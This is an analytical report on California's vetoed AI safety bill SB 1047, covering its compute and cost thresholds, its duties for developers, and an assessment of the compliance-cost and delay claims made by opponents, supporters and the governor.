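# What California's SB 1047 Would Have Cost AI Developers, and Whether It Would Have Slowed Them

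## What SB 1047 required, and of whom

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on the companies that train the most expensive AI models. A company would have had to write a safety plan before training such a model, test the model before using or releasing it, hire an outside auditor every year and report serious incidents to the state's Attorney General. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so every figure for its cost, or for the delay it would have caused, is an estimate.

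The bill's duties all concern "critical harm," which includes mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also includes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity count too. The model must have caused or "materially enabled" the harm, and harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere does not count.

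### From introduction to veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the early drafts were broader than the version that passed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, an analysis of one early draft, describes a bill that covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (additions and multiplications) and any model expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks. That draft also relied on a "positive safety determination", a developer's own finding that it could rule out hazardous capabilities.

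The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May. By early June Wiener had changed the "or" in the definition to an "and", so the bill now covered only models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The blogger thezvi wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that this edit "severely weakens" the bill. It meant the bill no longer covered a cheap model that matched an expensive one. An Assembly committee then added a threshold that regulators could adjust from 2027. It also added a requirement for an auditor's certificate before release, which the final bill replaced with a yearly audit.

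The last large changes to the bill came on 15 August, after talks with industry. According to Tech Policy Press, the amendments replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, reduced the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred, gave small-scale fine-tuners more protection, and lowered the legal standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Reasonable care means what a court judges a careful developer would do in the circumstances. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed 30–9 the next day. Cost claims from the spring of 2024 therefore apply to an earlier, stricter version of the bill.

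### The two-part threshold

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to a "covered model". To be one, a newly trained model had to pass both of these tests:

- more than 10^26 operations in training;
- more than $100 million for that quantity of computing, at the average market price of cloud computing when training started.

Only computing counted towards the $100 million. The bill attached the price to "the quantity of computing power", so researchers' salaries, data licences and office rent did not count. A company that owned its chips had to price the run as if it had rented them. The developer made this estimate itself, and it had to be reasonable.

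A model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. The two thresholds coincide at a price of $1 per 10^18 operations. At $2, a run of 10^26 operations costs $200 million, so the operations test determines coverage. At 50 cents, the dollar test determines coverage, and a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations without any duties. Since computing tends to get cheaper, the dollar test would probably have mattered more each year.

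From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency was to reset the number of operations by regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed in *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for a hearing that June, that only the legislature could change the $100 million figure. The bill itself raised that figure with inflation from 2026.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, had its own thresholds. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a computing cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. The final text required both conditions, though popular summaries often gave only the $10 million. At $1 per 10^18 operations, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so a company could have spent well over $10 million on fine-tuning without taking on a developer's duties under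 the bill.

Below that line the result was a derivative, meaning a copy of a covered model, whether unmodified, modified or combined with other software, that is not itself a new covered model. The original developer remained largely responsible for derivatives. The Assembly committee doubted that this was workable. It pointed to leaked and possibly unreliable figures that put GPT-4's training at 13 trillion tokens (word fragments), while OpenAI's own guidance suggested that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 starts to change a model's behaviour. The August text may have eased the problem, intentionally or not. Read literally, its list of derivatives includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million or someone has also combined the copy with other software.

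SB 1047 had no rule for how to count abandoned training branches, machine-generated data, or distillation, where a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) discuss these grey areas in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They note that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, leaves out the computing that went into its teacher. They also recommend that a law's duties apply when a model passes either a cost limit or a computing limit, because a developer can trade one for the other. SB 1047's duties applied only when a model passed both, so a developer near the line could avoid them by staying under one.

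The bill defined a developer as a person or company that performs the initial training of a covered model, wherever its headquarters or data centres were. In practice it would have applied to any developer that does business in California, so moving to Texas would not have avoided the cost of compliance. Giving up Californian customers might have, but the lost business would have cost far more than compliance plausibly could.

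### Who would have been covered

SB 1047 would probably have applied to nobody in 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote in July of that year that no existing model was in scope and that the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, had used about 5 × 10^25 operations, half the bill's limit. The Assembly committee estimated that the leading models had used roughly a tenth of the limit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 5 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra.

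These figures are outside estimates, since most developers do not publish how much computing they use to train a model. When Epoch AI has to infer computing from a model's benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Gemini Ultra figure rests partly on that method, and if it is too low by that factor, the model used 1.1 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. The best reading of the evidence is that nobody had crossed the threshold, with the possible exception of Gemini Ultra's developer.

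That changed within weeks of the date the bill would have taken effect. The paper *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (February 2025) reported no known model above 10^26 operations. That same month xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok-3, which Epoch AI puts at 4.6 × 10^26 and considers one of its more precise estimates. A model that size also passes the dollar test, unless cloud computing cost less than about 22 cents per 10^18 operations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 could fall on either side of 10^26. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is 1.5 × 10^26, with a probable range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

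Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about ten notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80 for 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. The largest training runs may have grown more slowly than these projections imply. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that developers ran short of chips and also found more efficient ways to turn computing into performance. A summary that Epoch AI still published in mid-2026 listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run.

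The covered models would have come from a small number of companies. Epoch AI names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta as the frontier developers with the most computing power, and those five are the most likely to have had a covered model in 2026. The published figures are not enough to tell whether a sixth or even a tenth company would have had one too.

The number of models may matter more to those five than the number of companies. Epoch AI counts a base model and the versions its developer trains further as one model, but on a plain reading of SB 1047, a lab that put another 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million into a covered model created a new covered model with its own duties.

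### The duties and when they applied

The table lists what the bill required of developers. "Internal use" means a developer's use of its own model for anything other than training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. The "protocol" is the written safety and security protocol a developer had to have in place before training.

| Moment | What the developer had to do | In force from |
|---|---|---|
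| Before training | Protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | 1 January 2025* |
| Before training | Be able to shut down promptly the training run, the model and the derivatives it controls | 1 January 2025* |
| Before training | Write and implement the protocol, put senior staff in charge of it, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the Attorney General | 1 January 2025* |
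| Before training | Take reasonable care over any other appropriate measures against unreasonable risk | 1 January 2025* |
| Before internal use or release | Assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them | 1 January 2025* |
| Before internal use or release | Take reasonable care to add safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable to it | 1 January 2025* |
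| Before internal use or release | Hold the model back if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | 1 January 2025* |
| Within 30 days after first internal use or release | Send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance | 1 January 2025* |
| Yearly | Review the protocol and safeguards, and renew the statement of compliance while the model remains in use | 1 January 2025* |
| Yearly | Hire an independent auditor and publish a redacted audit report | 1 January 2026 |
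| Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident | Report it to the Attorney General | 1 January 2025* |
| Throughout | Keep protocols, test results and audit reports for as long as the model is available plus five years; protect whistleblowers and run an anonymous internal channel for them | 1 January 2025* |

*The bill set no date for these duties. The starred date follows from California's usual rule that ordinary bills the governor signs in the autumn become law on the next 1 January. CalChamber (2023), the state's chamber of commerce, described this rule for the previous year's bills.

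Civil penalties for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat to public safety would have begun on 1 January 2026, a year after most of the duties took effect, although the Attorney General could have asked a court for an order before then. The Government Operations Agency would have had until 1 January 2027 to issue its first regulations on thresholds and audits, so the first year of audits would have run without them.

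The bill did not say how it applied to a training run already under way when it took effect. Developers had to meet some duties "before beginning" training, which would have been impossible for such a run. They could still have met the duties that applied before release, and Grok-3, released in February 2025, might have been the first model those duties applied to.

The bill also required cloud companies and anyone else who operated a large computing cluster to identify customers who used enough computing to train a covered model, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down those customers' work. A cluster counted as large if it had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Developers that rent their chips might have paid for some of this through their cloud bills.

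### Added cost and added delay

A list of duties is not yet a list of costs, because some developers already did part of the work. The useful quantity is **added cost**: the cost of meeting a duty minus what the developer would have spent on the same work anyway. **Added delay** is the corresponding quantity for time:

added delay = max(0, time required − time already spent)

"Time already spent" includes work the developer would have done without the law and work it can do while something else is delaying the launch. The zero is there because the law does not make the launch any earlier for a developer that already tests for longer than the law requires.

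As an invented example, suppose a duty requires five people to spend 30 working days testing a model before release. A company that would have run 25 days of the same tests anyway is delayed by max(0, 30 − 25) = 5 days, and one that would have run 40 days is delayed by max(0, 30 − 40) = 0 days. A company that had planned no tests is delayed by the full 30 days if it starts after training ends. If it can do 20 days' worth of the tests on partly trained versions of the model during training, the delay falls to 10 days, and if it can do all of them during training, there is no delay.

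The developer still has to pay the five people for all 30 days, so a duty may be expensive without slowing anything down. The total delay from several duties also depends on how the work is divided. Three duties that take 10, 6 and 4 days postpone a release by 20 days if one team does them in turn, but by 10 if three teams work at the same time.

The effect of a delay also depends on what is delayed. If a release comes ten days late, the developer loses ten days of sales and perhaps some ground to a competitor, but its researchers can work on the next model in the meantime. A late start to training is worse, because it delays every later step and may leave expensive chips idle. SB 1047 could have caused either kind of delay. Its first group of duties applied before training, and its second applied before internal use as well as before release. On a plain reading, a lab that wanted to use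 its new model to write code for the next one would have had to finish the assessment and safeguards first, so the second group could have delayed its research as well as its releases.

### Two example developers

This report estimates the bill's effects on two hypothetical companies. The **established lab** spends $500 million on computing for a training run. It already has a safety framework (a published policy on testing for and handling severe risks), publishes system cards (documents that report the tests and risks of each model it releases) and employs safety staff. The **newcomer** spends $120 million on computing for its training run and has no safety framework. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the established lab's run uses 5 × 10^26 operations, about as many as Grok 4's, and the newcomer's uses 1.2 × 10^26, just enough for the bill to cover it.

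Both cases assume that **an hour of staff time costs $200**, including pay, benefits and overheads, or about $416,000 for a full working year of 2,080 hours. This rate may be too low for a senior AI researcher and too high for a compliance officer. It excludes auditors' fees, outside specialists and computing for tests, which need separate estimates.

In the example above, five people working eight-hour days for 30 days come to 1,200 hours, or $240,000. The newcomer would incur the full cost because it had no tests planned. The established lab had already planned 25 of the 30 days, so it would add only 200 hours, or $40,000. This report calculated the dollar and day figures for these two companies, including the low and high values for each duty, from stated assumptions, and no agency or developer has published them.

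One per cent of the budget for the established lab's training run is $5 million, which pays for 25,000 staff hours, or about twelve people for a year. One per cent of the newcomer's budget is $1.2 million, which pays for about three people for a year. A duty that costs $1 million regardless of company size is 0.2% of the first budget and 0.8% of the second.

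## What opponents and supporters said it would cost

The public debate over SB 1047 included very few estimates of what compliance would cost. OpenAI (2024), Anthropic (2024) and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent California politicians letters about the bill, but none estimated the hours or dollars needed to comply with any duty. The economic study that the bill's opponents publicised contained no such estimate either.

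### The Encina study

The consultancy Encina Advisors concluded in *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills*, a six-page slide deck dated 12 August 2024, that SB 1047 would cause "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries to shut down or leave the state. It said the bill would create uncertainty about liability for both start-ups and established companies. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of business groups against the bill, repeated the conclusion in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*.

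Encina counted what California already had: 32 of the 50 companies on a Forbes list of promising private AI firms, $27.4 billion of start-up funding in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2023, and a large number of well-paid workers. These figures show how much the state could lose in principle, but they would be the same whatever the bill required. Encina did not estimate how many companies the bill covers, what compliance would cost them or how many would rather leave than pay, all of which an analyst needs to predict whether the bill would drive companies out.

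The funding figure even suggests that most start-ups had little to fear. The $27.4 billion came in 803 deals averaging about $34 million, so a company that spent all the money from an average deal on computing would have got a third of the way to the $100 million threshold. Some deals were far larger, but the companies that received them could best afford to comply.

The employment figures cover far too many people. Encina took them from federal statistical category 541715, which covers research in engineering and the natural sciences but leaves out biotechnology and nanotechnology. The category had 3,496 workplaces in California in 2023, with 111,259 employees and $24.0 billion in wages. According to Encina, it includes companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, but it also includes a private laboratory that studies batteries. Anthropic told the legislature in July 2024 that it employed "hundreds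 of people in California", less than 1% of the category's employees.

Encina also calculated that these workers paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax, assuming they all file as single people. It did not estimate how much of that total the bill put at risk. As an invented example, if covered developers employ 10% of these workers and the bill drives away 5% of those jobs, the state loses 0.10 × 0.05 × $1.86 billion, or $9.3 million a year. Other guesses would give an answer ten times larger or smaller, and nothing in the study helps a reader choose between them.

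Encina also made an arithmetic mistake. It reported that California's revenue from capital gains taxes rose from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion over ten years, and called this a 32% increase. The increase is about 132%, so someone probably dropped a digit. CalChamber repeated the 32% figure. The correct figure would have made the opponents' case sound stronger, so the mistake looks like carelessness rather than bias, but it suggests that nobody checked the numbers very carefully.

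Encina argued that start-ups could not tell whether the bill applied to them, because it was unclear what counted toward the $100 million threshold. It quoted Andreessen Horowitz, which had asked on 19 June whether the figure included data, researchers' salaries, earlier training runs, human feedback, or the cost of a base model that someone else had trained. The bill had already answered most of these questions, because the text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed for its 18 June hearing counted only the cost of computing. The question about earlier training runs was fair, since neither that text nor the final one settled it.

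Encina also argued that developers might be unable to meet their duty to affirm that no unreasonable risk remained, because researchers had shown in 2023 that a single automated attack could get past the safeguards of several leading models. This would be a serious problem if the bill had required unbreakable safeguards, but the bill concerned unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a model that produces offensive text after an attack falls far short of that. The August amendments, made three days after the date on the study, also lowered the standard to reasonable care.

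### Would companies have left California?

Like Encina, OpenAI predicted departures, writing that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The trade group Chamber of Progress made the same prediction about companies, as the title of its *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* suggests. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from San Jose, wrote to Senator Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), and OpenAI quoted her warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California.

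The bill would still have covered a developer that moved its headquarters out of California but kept doing business there. Wiener had evidently made a similar point in a letter of 1 July, since Andreessen Horowitz disputed it in its reply. The firm pointed out that the text did not require a developer to do business in California or have any other link with the state. Courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders, so the firm argued that developers could escape the bill by moving away.

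The firm had a point about the wording, but the presumption matters most for conduct that has nothing to do with the state. A company that sells Californians access to a model has an obvious connection with California. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California ban on selling pork from pigs confined too tightly, wherever they were raised. The duties before training would have been harder to defend on this basis, since a training run in Texas is not a sale in California. A developer that moved might therefore have won a partial exemption after years of litigation, which seems too little to justify relocating several hundred researchers.

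Withholding a model from California would have been a more effective way to avoid the bill, and Andreessen Horowitz had some evidence that companies do this. That summer, Meta had announced that it would not release a new Llama model in the European Union, and Apple had said it might delay some AI features there. However, the article Andreessen Horowitz cited on Apple attributes the delay to the EU's law on large technology platforms, which is about competition and has little to do with safety testing. Withdrawal would also have been awkward for a company based in San Francisco, because the bill covered internal use and its Californian staff would have had to stop using the model too.

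The firm's remaining evidence was about California in general. Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had moved their headquarters to Texas, and San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. Companies were already leaving California before anyone had drafted SB 1047. To show that the bill would make more of them leave, its opponents needed to estimate how the cost of compliance compared with the other costs of doing business in the state.

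The prediction is even weaker for start-ups. A start-up below the threshold would have had none of the bill's duties for developers, so it would have saved nothing by leaving. Some founders might have left anyway because they were irritated or wrongly believed that the bill covered them, a belief the opponents' campaign may have encouraged.

### What the AI developers wrote

OpenAI sent its letter on 21 August, six days after the last large amendments, so its criticisms apply to something close to the final bill. Most of the letter is an argument that the federal government should regulate advanced AI, especially where national security is involved. OpenAI addressed pace in only one sentence, writing that the bill would threaten California's growth and "slow the pace of innovation". It did not say which of the bill's requirements would cause the slowdown, or how. OpenAI also wrote that the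 voluntary safety commitments it had made to the White House "reinforced our existing practices". If so, much of the testing that SB 1047 required would have added little to OpenAI's costs.

Meta objected in writing in June to an earlier version of the bill. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, who complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of unrealistic obligations on developers that publish their models. The first complaint is partly about cost, because a company cannot budget for a test that nobody has defined. But the bill mostly let developers choose their own tests, so the lack of a standard would have given them freedom as well as legal risk. Google also sent Wiener a letter of concern, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

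Anthropic's two letters are the most useful because Anthropic already had a safety framework and compared the bill with its own experience. It did not support the bill in July, but it wrote that it had applied its framework to two major product launches and found the framework "a reasonable burden" for any company with the resources to train a covered model. Its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting the framework, and the first launch still uncovered many ambiguities. A newcomer would have had to do some of this work before its first covered training run.

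What worried Anthropic in July was mainly the state's power to say what a good framework contains, and to sue before any harm had occurred. It thought that officials with no experience of building such models might simply be wrong about what reduces risk, and might make developers spend money on useless precautions. It also objected to several specific burdens:

- Training can last several months, so Anthropic considered it impractical to describe every later test completely and reproducibly before training begins.
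- It wanted 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours, because a short deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident.
- It thought that the checks on cloud customers duplicated federal requirements.
- The whistleblower rules extended to contractors, which could have brought in anyone from data labellers to food vendors.

The August amendments adopted many of Anthropic's proposals. In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had asked for. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It expected "a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours" and was much less worried about innovation than before. It still had concerns about the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and some of the whistleblower rules, but thought these would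 probably be manageable if the state applied the law sensibly.

This is the best evidence in the debate on what a well-prepared developer would have faced, because it comes from Anthropic, which expected to be covered, had done similar work, and had criticised the same bill a month earlier. But Anthropic might not have minded a law that burdened its less careful competitors more than itself, and a burden that is feasible for "companies like ours" could still be heavy for a company without a safety team. Neither letter estimates how many days the bill would have added to a release.

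### Investors, start-ups and trade groups

Andreessen Horowitz made the fullest argument that the bill would be costly for small companies. On 2 August, the firm argued that large software companies have "armies of lawyers", while start-ups would have to pay expensive outside counsel to prepare the certifications that the bill then required under penalty of perjury. It added that yearly reviews and audits might look simple to a large company but would be a substantial burden for a start-up.

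Fixed costs do weigh more on a small budget, but the firm gave weak evidence that the bill would cover start-ups. It wrote that even early-stage AI companies "routinely exceed" the $100 million threshold, because many had raised more than that from investors. Companies also spend that money on salaries, offices, failed experiments and computing to serve customers, so a company could raise $300 million without spending $100 million on computing for any one model.

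The firm's claims about fine-tuning were even less accurate. The fine-tuning clause applied to people who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model that was already covered. The firm illustrated how many models the clause would catch by counting existing models above that threshold, and found at least three. No covered model existed, with the possible exception of Gemini Ultra, so the correct count was zero or very close to it. The firm also wrote that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, but it would not have applied to modifications below the fine-tuning threshold.

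The August amendments made some of these complaints obsolete within two weeks. They dealt with the complaint about perjury and, according to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. The final bill still required a yearly audit, so Andreessen Horowitz's point about that cost still applied.

Chamber of Progress criticized an older version of the bill, writing that anyone developing a covered model had to affirm, before testing it, that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. CalChamber called a later form of this rule a catch-22 that would prevent companies from training advanced models at all. But the Senate Judiciary Committee explained that even under the March text, a developer that could not make the safety determination could still train its model if it put safeguards in place, unless an unreasonable risk remained.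 Developers that could make the determination were exempt from most of the bill's duties. The determination caused confusion, and the Assembly committee's amendments removed it in June.

Chamber of Progress also quoted its lawyer Jess Miers, who feared that developers would need "substantial upfront investment in compliance and monitoring infrastructure" long before they knew whether a product was viable. This objection is more reasonable, because some of the bill's duties applied before training, when a developer has no revenue from the model. But a developer at that stage is also about to spend at least $100 million on computing, with the same uncertainty about the product.

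Many start-up founders and their backers opposed the bill. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, a page that collects opponents' statements, lists a letter from 110 AI founders and experts and a statement from 144 founders linked to the start-up incubator Y Combinator. It quotes the investor Steve Jurvetson, who expected "lots of work for lawyers and bureaucrats", and the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley, who worried that researchers would feel unsafe trying out ideas. Stanley was reacting to the duties that applied before training, and he was one of the few opponents to suggest how the bill might slow research itself. But researchers try out most ideas on small models, which the final bill did not cover.

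Trade groups raised similar objections to several versions of the bill. In May, the software industry association SIIA (2024) published a coalition letter arguing that the state should wait for federal standards because regulatory uncertainty would discourage innovation. In August, NetChoice (2024), another industry association, predicted in a coalition letter that the amended text would create "burdensome compliance costs" and uncertainty about which models were in scope. The concern about scope had some merit because the operations threshold could change starting in 2027, but the $100 million minimum confined the uncertainty to companies with very large computing budgets.

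CalChamber (2024) asked Newsom for a veto on 6 September, after the bill had passed. It still criticised the bill for "demanding unrealistic guarantees" and imposing liability "regardless of culpability". Neither phrase fits a law based on reasonable care, under which a developer that behaved carefully would have had a defence even if something went wrong. CalChamber also called the checks on cloud customers "industry-killing", which exaggerates the burden of finding out who is renting enough computing to train a covered model.

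### The supporters' answer

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied to the critics in its June analysis of the bill. "To set the record straight," it wrote, "SB 1047's requirements are not onerous." It argued that the bill affected only models with more than $100 million of computing, that the risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and "procedures these developers already claim to implement", and that developers only had to be able to shut down models they controlled. It denied that the bill created exorbitant costs for start-ups training large models.

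The committee did not count hours either, so its finding is a judgement, as the opponents' predictions were. It is better supported, though, because it refers to particular duties and explains why each might cost little. The word "claim" matters because companies may not do what they say. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but in August Anthropic wrote that some companies had still not adopted one and that others had been vague. The law would have added little testing cost for a company that already tested its models as it said it did, but a company that would not otherwise have kept its promises would have had the added cost of keeping them.

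The committee's remark about existing procedures also applied to the risk assessments, not everything else in the bill. Without a law, few developers would have hired an outside auditor every year or sent the Attorney General signed statements of compliance. The June text also required an auditor's certificate, which the final bill dropped. From 2028, that requirement could have kept a developer from selling a finished model while it waited for the certificate.

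Senator Wiener published a letter objecting to "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" by Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, Fortune (2024) reported. When OpenAI came out against the bill, he replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision" and had acknowledged that the bill was implementable, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), he described the bill as asking AI companies to carry out safety evaluations they had already publicly committed to.

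Wiener was nearly right about the first point. OpenAI objected to state agencies having a role in national security, which is a complaint about who regulates, and did not claim that any particular test or report was too expensive. But OpenAI did not write that it could implement the bill. Wiener seems to have inferred this from its silence, but a company that opposes a bill on principle has little reason to list every cost.

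Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Action Fund told the committee that the bill would place "sensible guardrails" on the most powerful systems while helping academics and start-ups compete. That help would presumably have come from CalCompute, a public computing cluster the bill proposed. Encode Justice stressed that the models the bill covered would cost at least $100 million and did not yet publicly exist. In the statements the committee printed, none of the sponsors estimated what a developer would pay.

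Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), who supported the bill, called it "the bare minimum" for effective regulation in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* and noted that it had no licensing regime. Developers would not have needed a government agency's permission to train a model, so they would have avoided the wait for an official decision, which is often the slowest part of regulation. Any delay would have come from the developer's own work, its lawyers' caution or a court.

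### The veto message

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected mainly that it selected models by their size and expense instead of by how people used them. He said it might therefore miss smaller models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. He also wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, and that the approach risked curtailing innovation. Those last two points were his only claims about burden or pace, and he did not adopt the opponents' predictions about cost.

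Newsom's veto message contains no estimate of compliance costs, and he did not say that developers would be unable to comply or would leave the state. He cited the same figure that Encina had used, that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but as a reason to take regulation seriously. His main objection is also hard to reconcile with the complaints about start-ups, because a law that covered small models in risky uses would have applied to many more companies than SB 1047, including some with very little money for compliance.

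### The missing estimate and the state's own costs

Neither Encina nor the Assembly committee nor the companies that wrote the letters discussed above tried to estimate the bill's cost by adding up the cost of each duty. The nearest official figure is a federal estimate of 5,000 hours for a different measure, a proposed rule on reporting by AI developers.

California law did not require an economic assessment of SB 1047. A state agency must assess the effects on businesses, jobs and investment when it proposes a "major regulation", meaning one that it expects to have an economic impact of more than $50 million in a year, but this rule does not apply to the legislature when it passes a bill. The Government Operations Agency might have had to produce an assessment later for its own regulations on thresholds and audits, but only if it expected their impact to exceed $50 million in a year. With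 five covered developers, that would take an average of more than $10 million each.

Legislative committees look mostly at what a bill would cost the state. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded only that the bill was "keyed fiscal", which means that it could affect the state's finances and had to go to a fiscal committee, and gave no dollar amount. The state would have had to pay for regulations, for the Attorney General's work on reports and lawsuits, and for the Board of Frontier Models, a body of appointed experts overseeing the regulations. CalCompute, a public investment unrelated to enforcing developers' duties, could have cost more than all of these together.

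A large state budget for SB 1047 would therefore be a poor measure of what developers would have paid. The June text linked the two by allowing the proposed Frontier Model Division to charge fees, including one for submitting a certification, up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme, so developers would have paid for part of their own supervision. The August amendments eliminated the Division before it could charge any fees.

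## Duties before training: security, shutdown and a written protocol

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it, have a way to shut it down and write a protocol. It could then have started training without official permission.

SB 1047 required developers to meet these duties "before beginning to initially train a covered model". Some of them could not be completed by then, such as the annual review and keeping the protocol on file for five years after the model's withdrawal. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes the duties as applying both before and during training, which makes more sense. The security measures, the shutdown capability and the protocol still had to exist on the first day of the run.

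### The finding that earlier drafts required

Much of the fear that SB 1047 would stop companies from training models came from a duty that was not in the final bill. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as introduced by Wiener, required every developer to decide before training whether it could make a positive safety determination. This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, while allowing for a safety margin and later modifications.

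Developers cannot test a model before training it, so the draft let them make the determination by comparison. The new model had to be one that would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than another model that either had its own determination or was outside the bill and obviously harmless. This could work for a company behind the frontier, but not for the one training the most capable model in the world, which had no stronger model to compare it with.

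That company could still train its model with safeguards in place, but only if no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. This condition was the main threat to the pace of development, because the company would have had to judge the risk of a model it had not yet trained, and cautious lawyers could have delayed training while they argued about it.

By June the determination had become an optional "limited duty exemption". MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes how Wiener had also relaxed the "reasonably exclude the possibility" standard. Developers now needed "reasonable assurance", which the draft defined as less than full or practical certainty. Those that claimed the exemption by honest mistake could report the error within 30 days of finishing training and stop operating the model until the developer met the remaining duties.

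The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then removed the exemption, partly because it saw little sense in exempting some models from a bill that treated all models above a certain size as inherently risky. It also deleted the ban on starting a training run while an unreasonable risk remained, and this change matters more to whether the bill would have delayed developers. Under the final text, a developer that had made its preparations could train a model whose risks it could not yet judge. An unreasonable risk would have blocked only the model's use and release.

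*Thoughts on SB 1047*, a blog post about an early version of the bill, predicted that perhaps three organisations would need to take the full precautions and that the others would claim an exemption by pointing to a stronger model. Its author later added a note regretting the exemption's removal, which made the bill more costly "while not improving safety".

The newcomer's model uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations, about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, so it would probably have been the weaker of the two. If xAI had obtained an exemption for Grok-3, the newcomer could have claimed one too and skipped the protocol, but the final bill required it to write a protocol.

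### Security against sophisticated attackers

The first duty was to put in place reasonable "administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. The protections had to suit the model's risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats", which the bill defined as attackers with sophisticated expertise and significant resources who can combine hacking, physical intrusion and deception. Foreign intelligence services are the obvious example. They would mostly want the model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it.

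How much this costs depends on how much protection is reasonable, and the range is enormous. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels in a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, and security researchers now use them as a common scale. Each level adds protection against a more capable attacker:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals who take easy opportunities
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
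- SL4: routine operations by the most capable states
- SL5: those states' top-priority operations

The RAND report also identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Blocking 37 of them may not make theft much harder, since a capable attacker can use the one that is left.

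IFP, an American think tank, proposes that the government build full-scale data centres at SL5, the top level, and expects this to take "tens of billions in funding". Even $10 billion would be 20 times the established lab's computing budget for its run and 83 times the newcomer's. But the government would own these facilities and many training runs could share them, so the figure is not an estimate of what one developer would pay to comply with a law.

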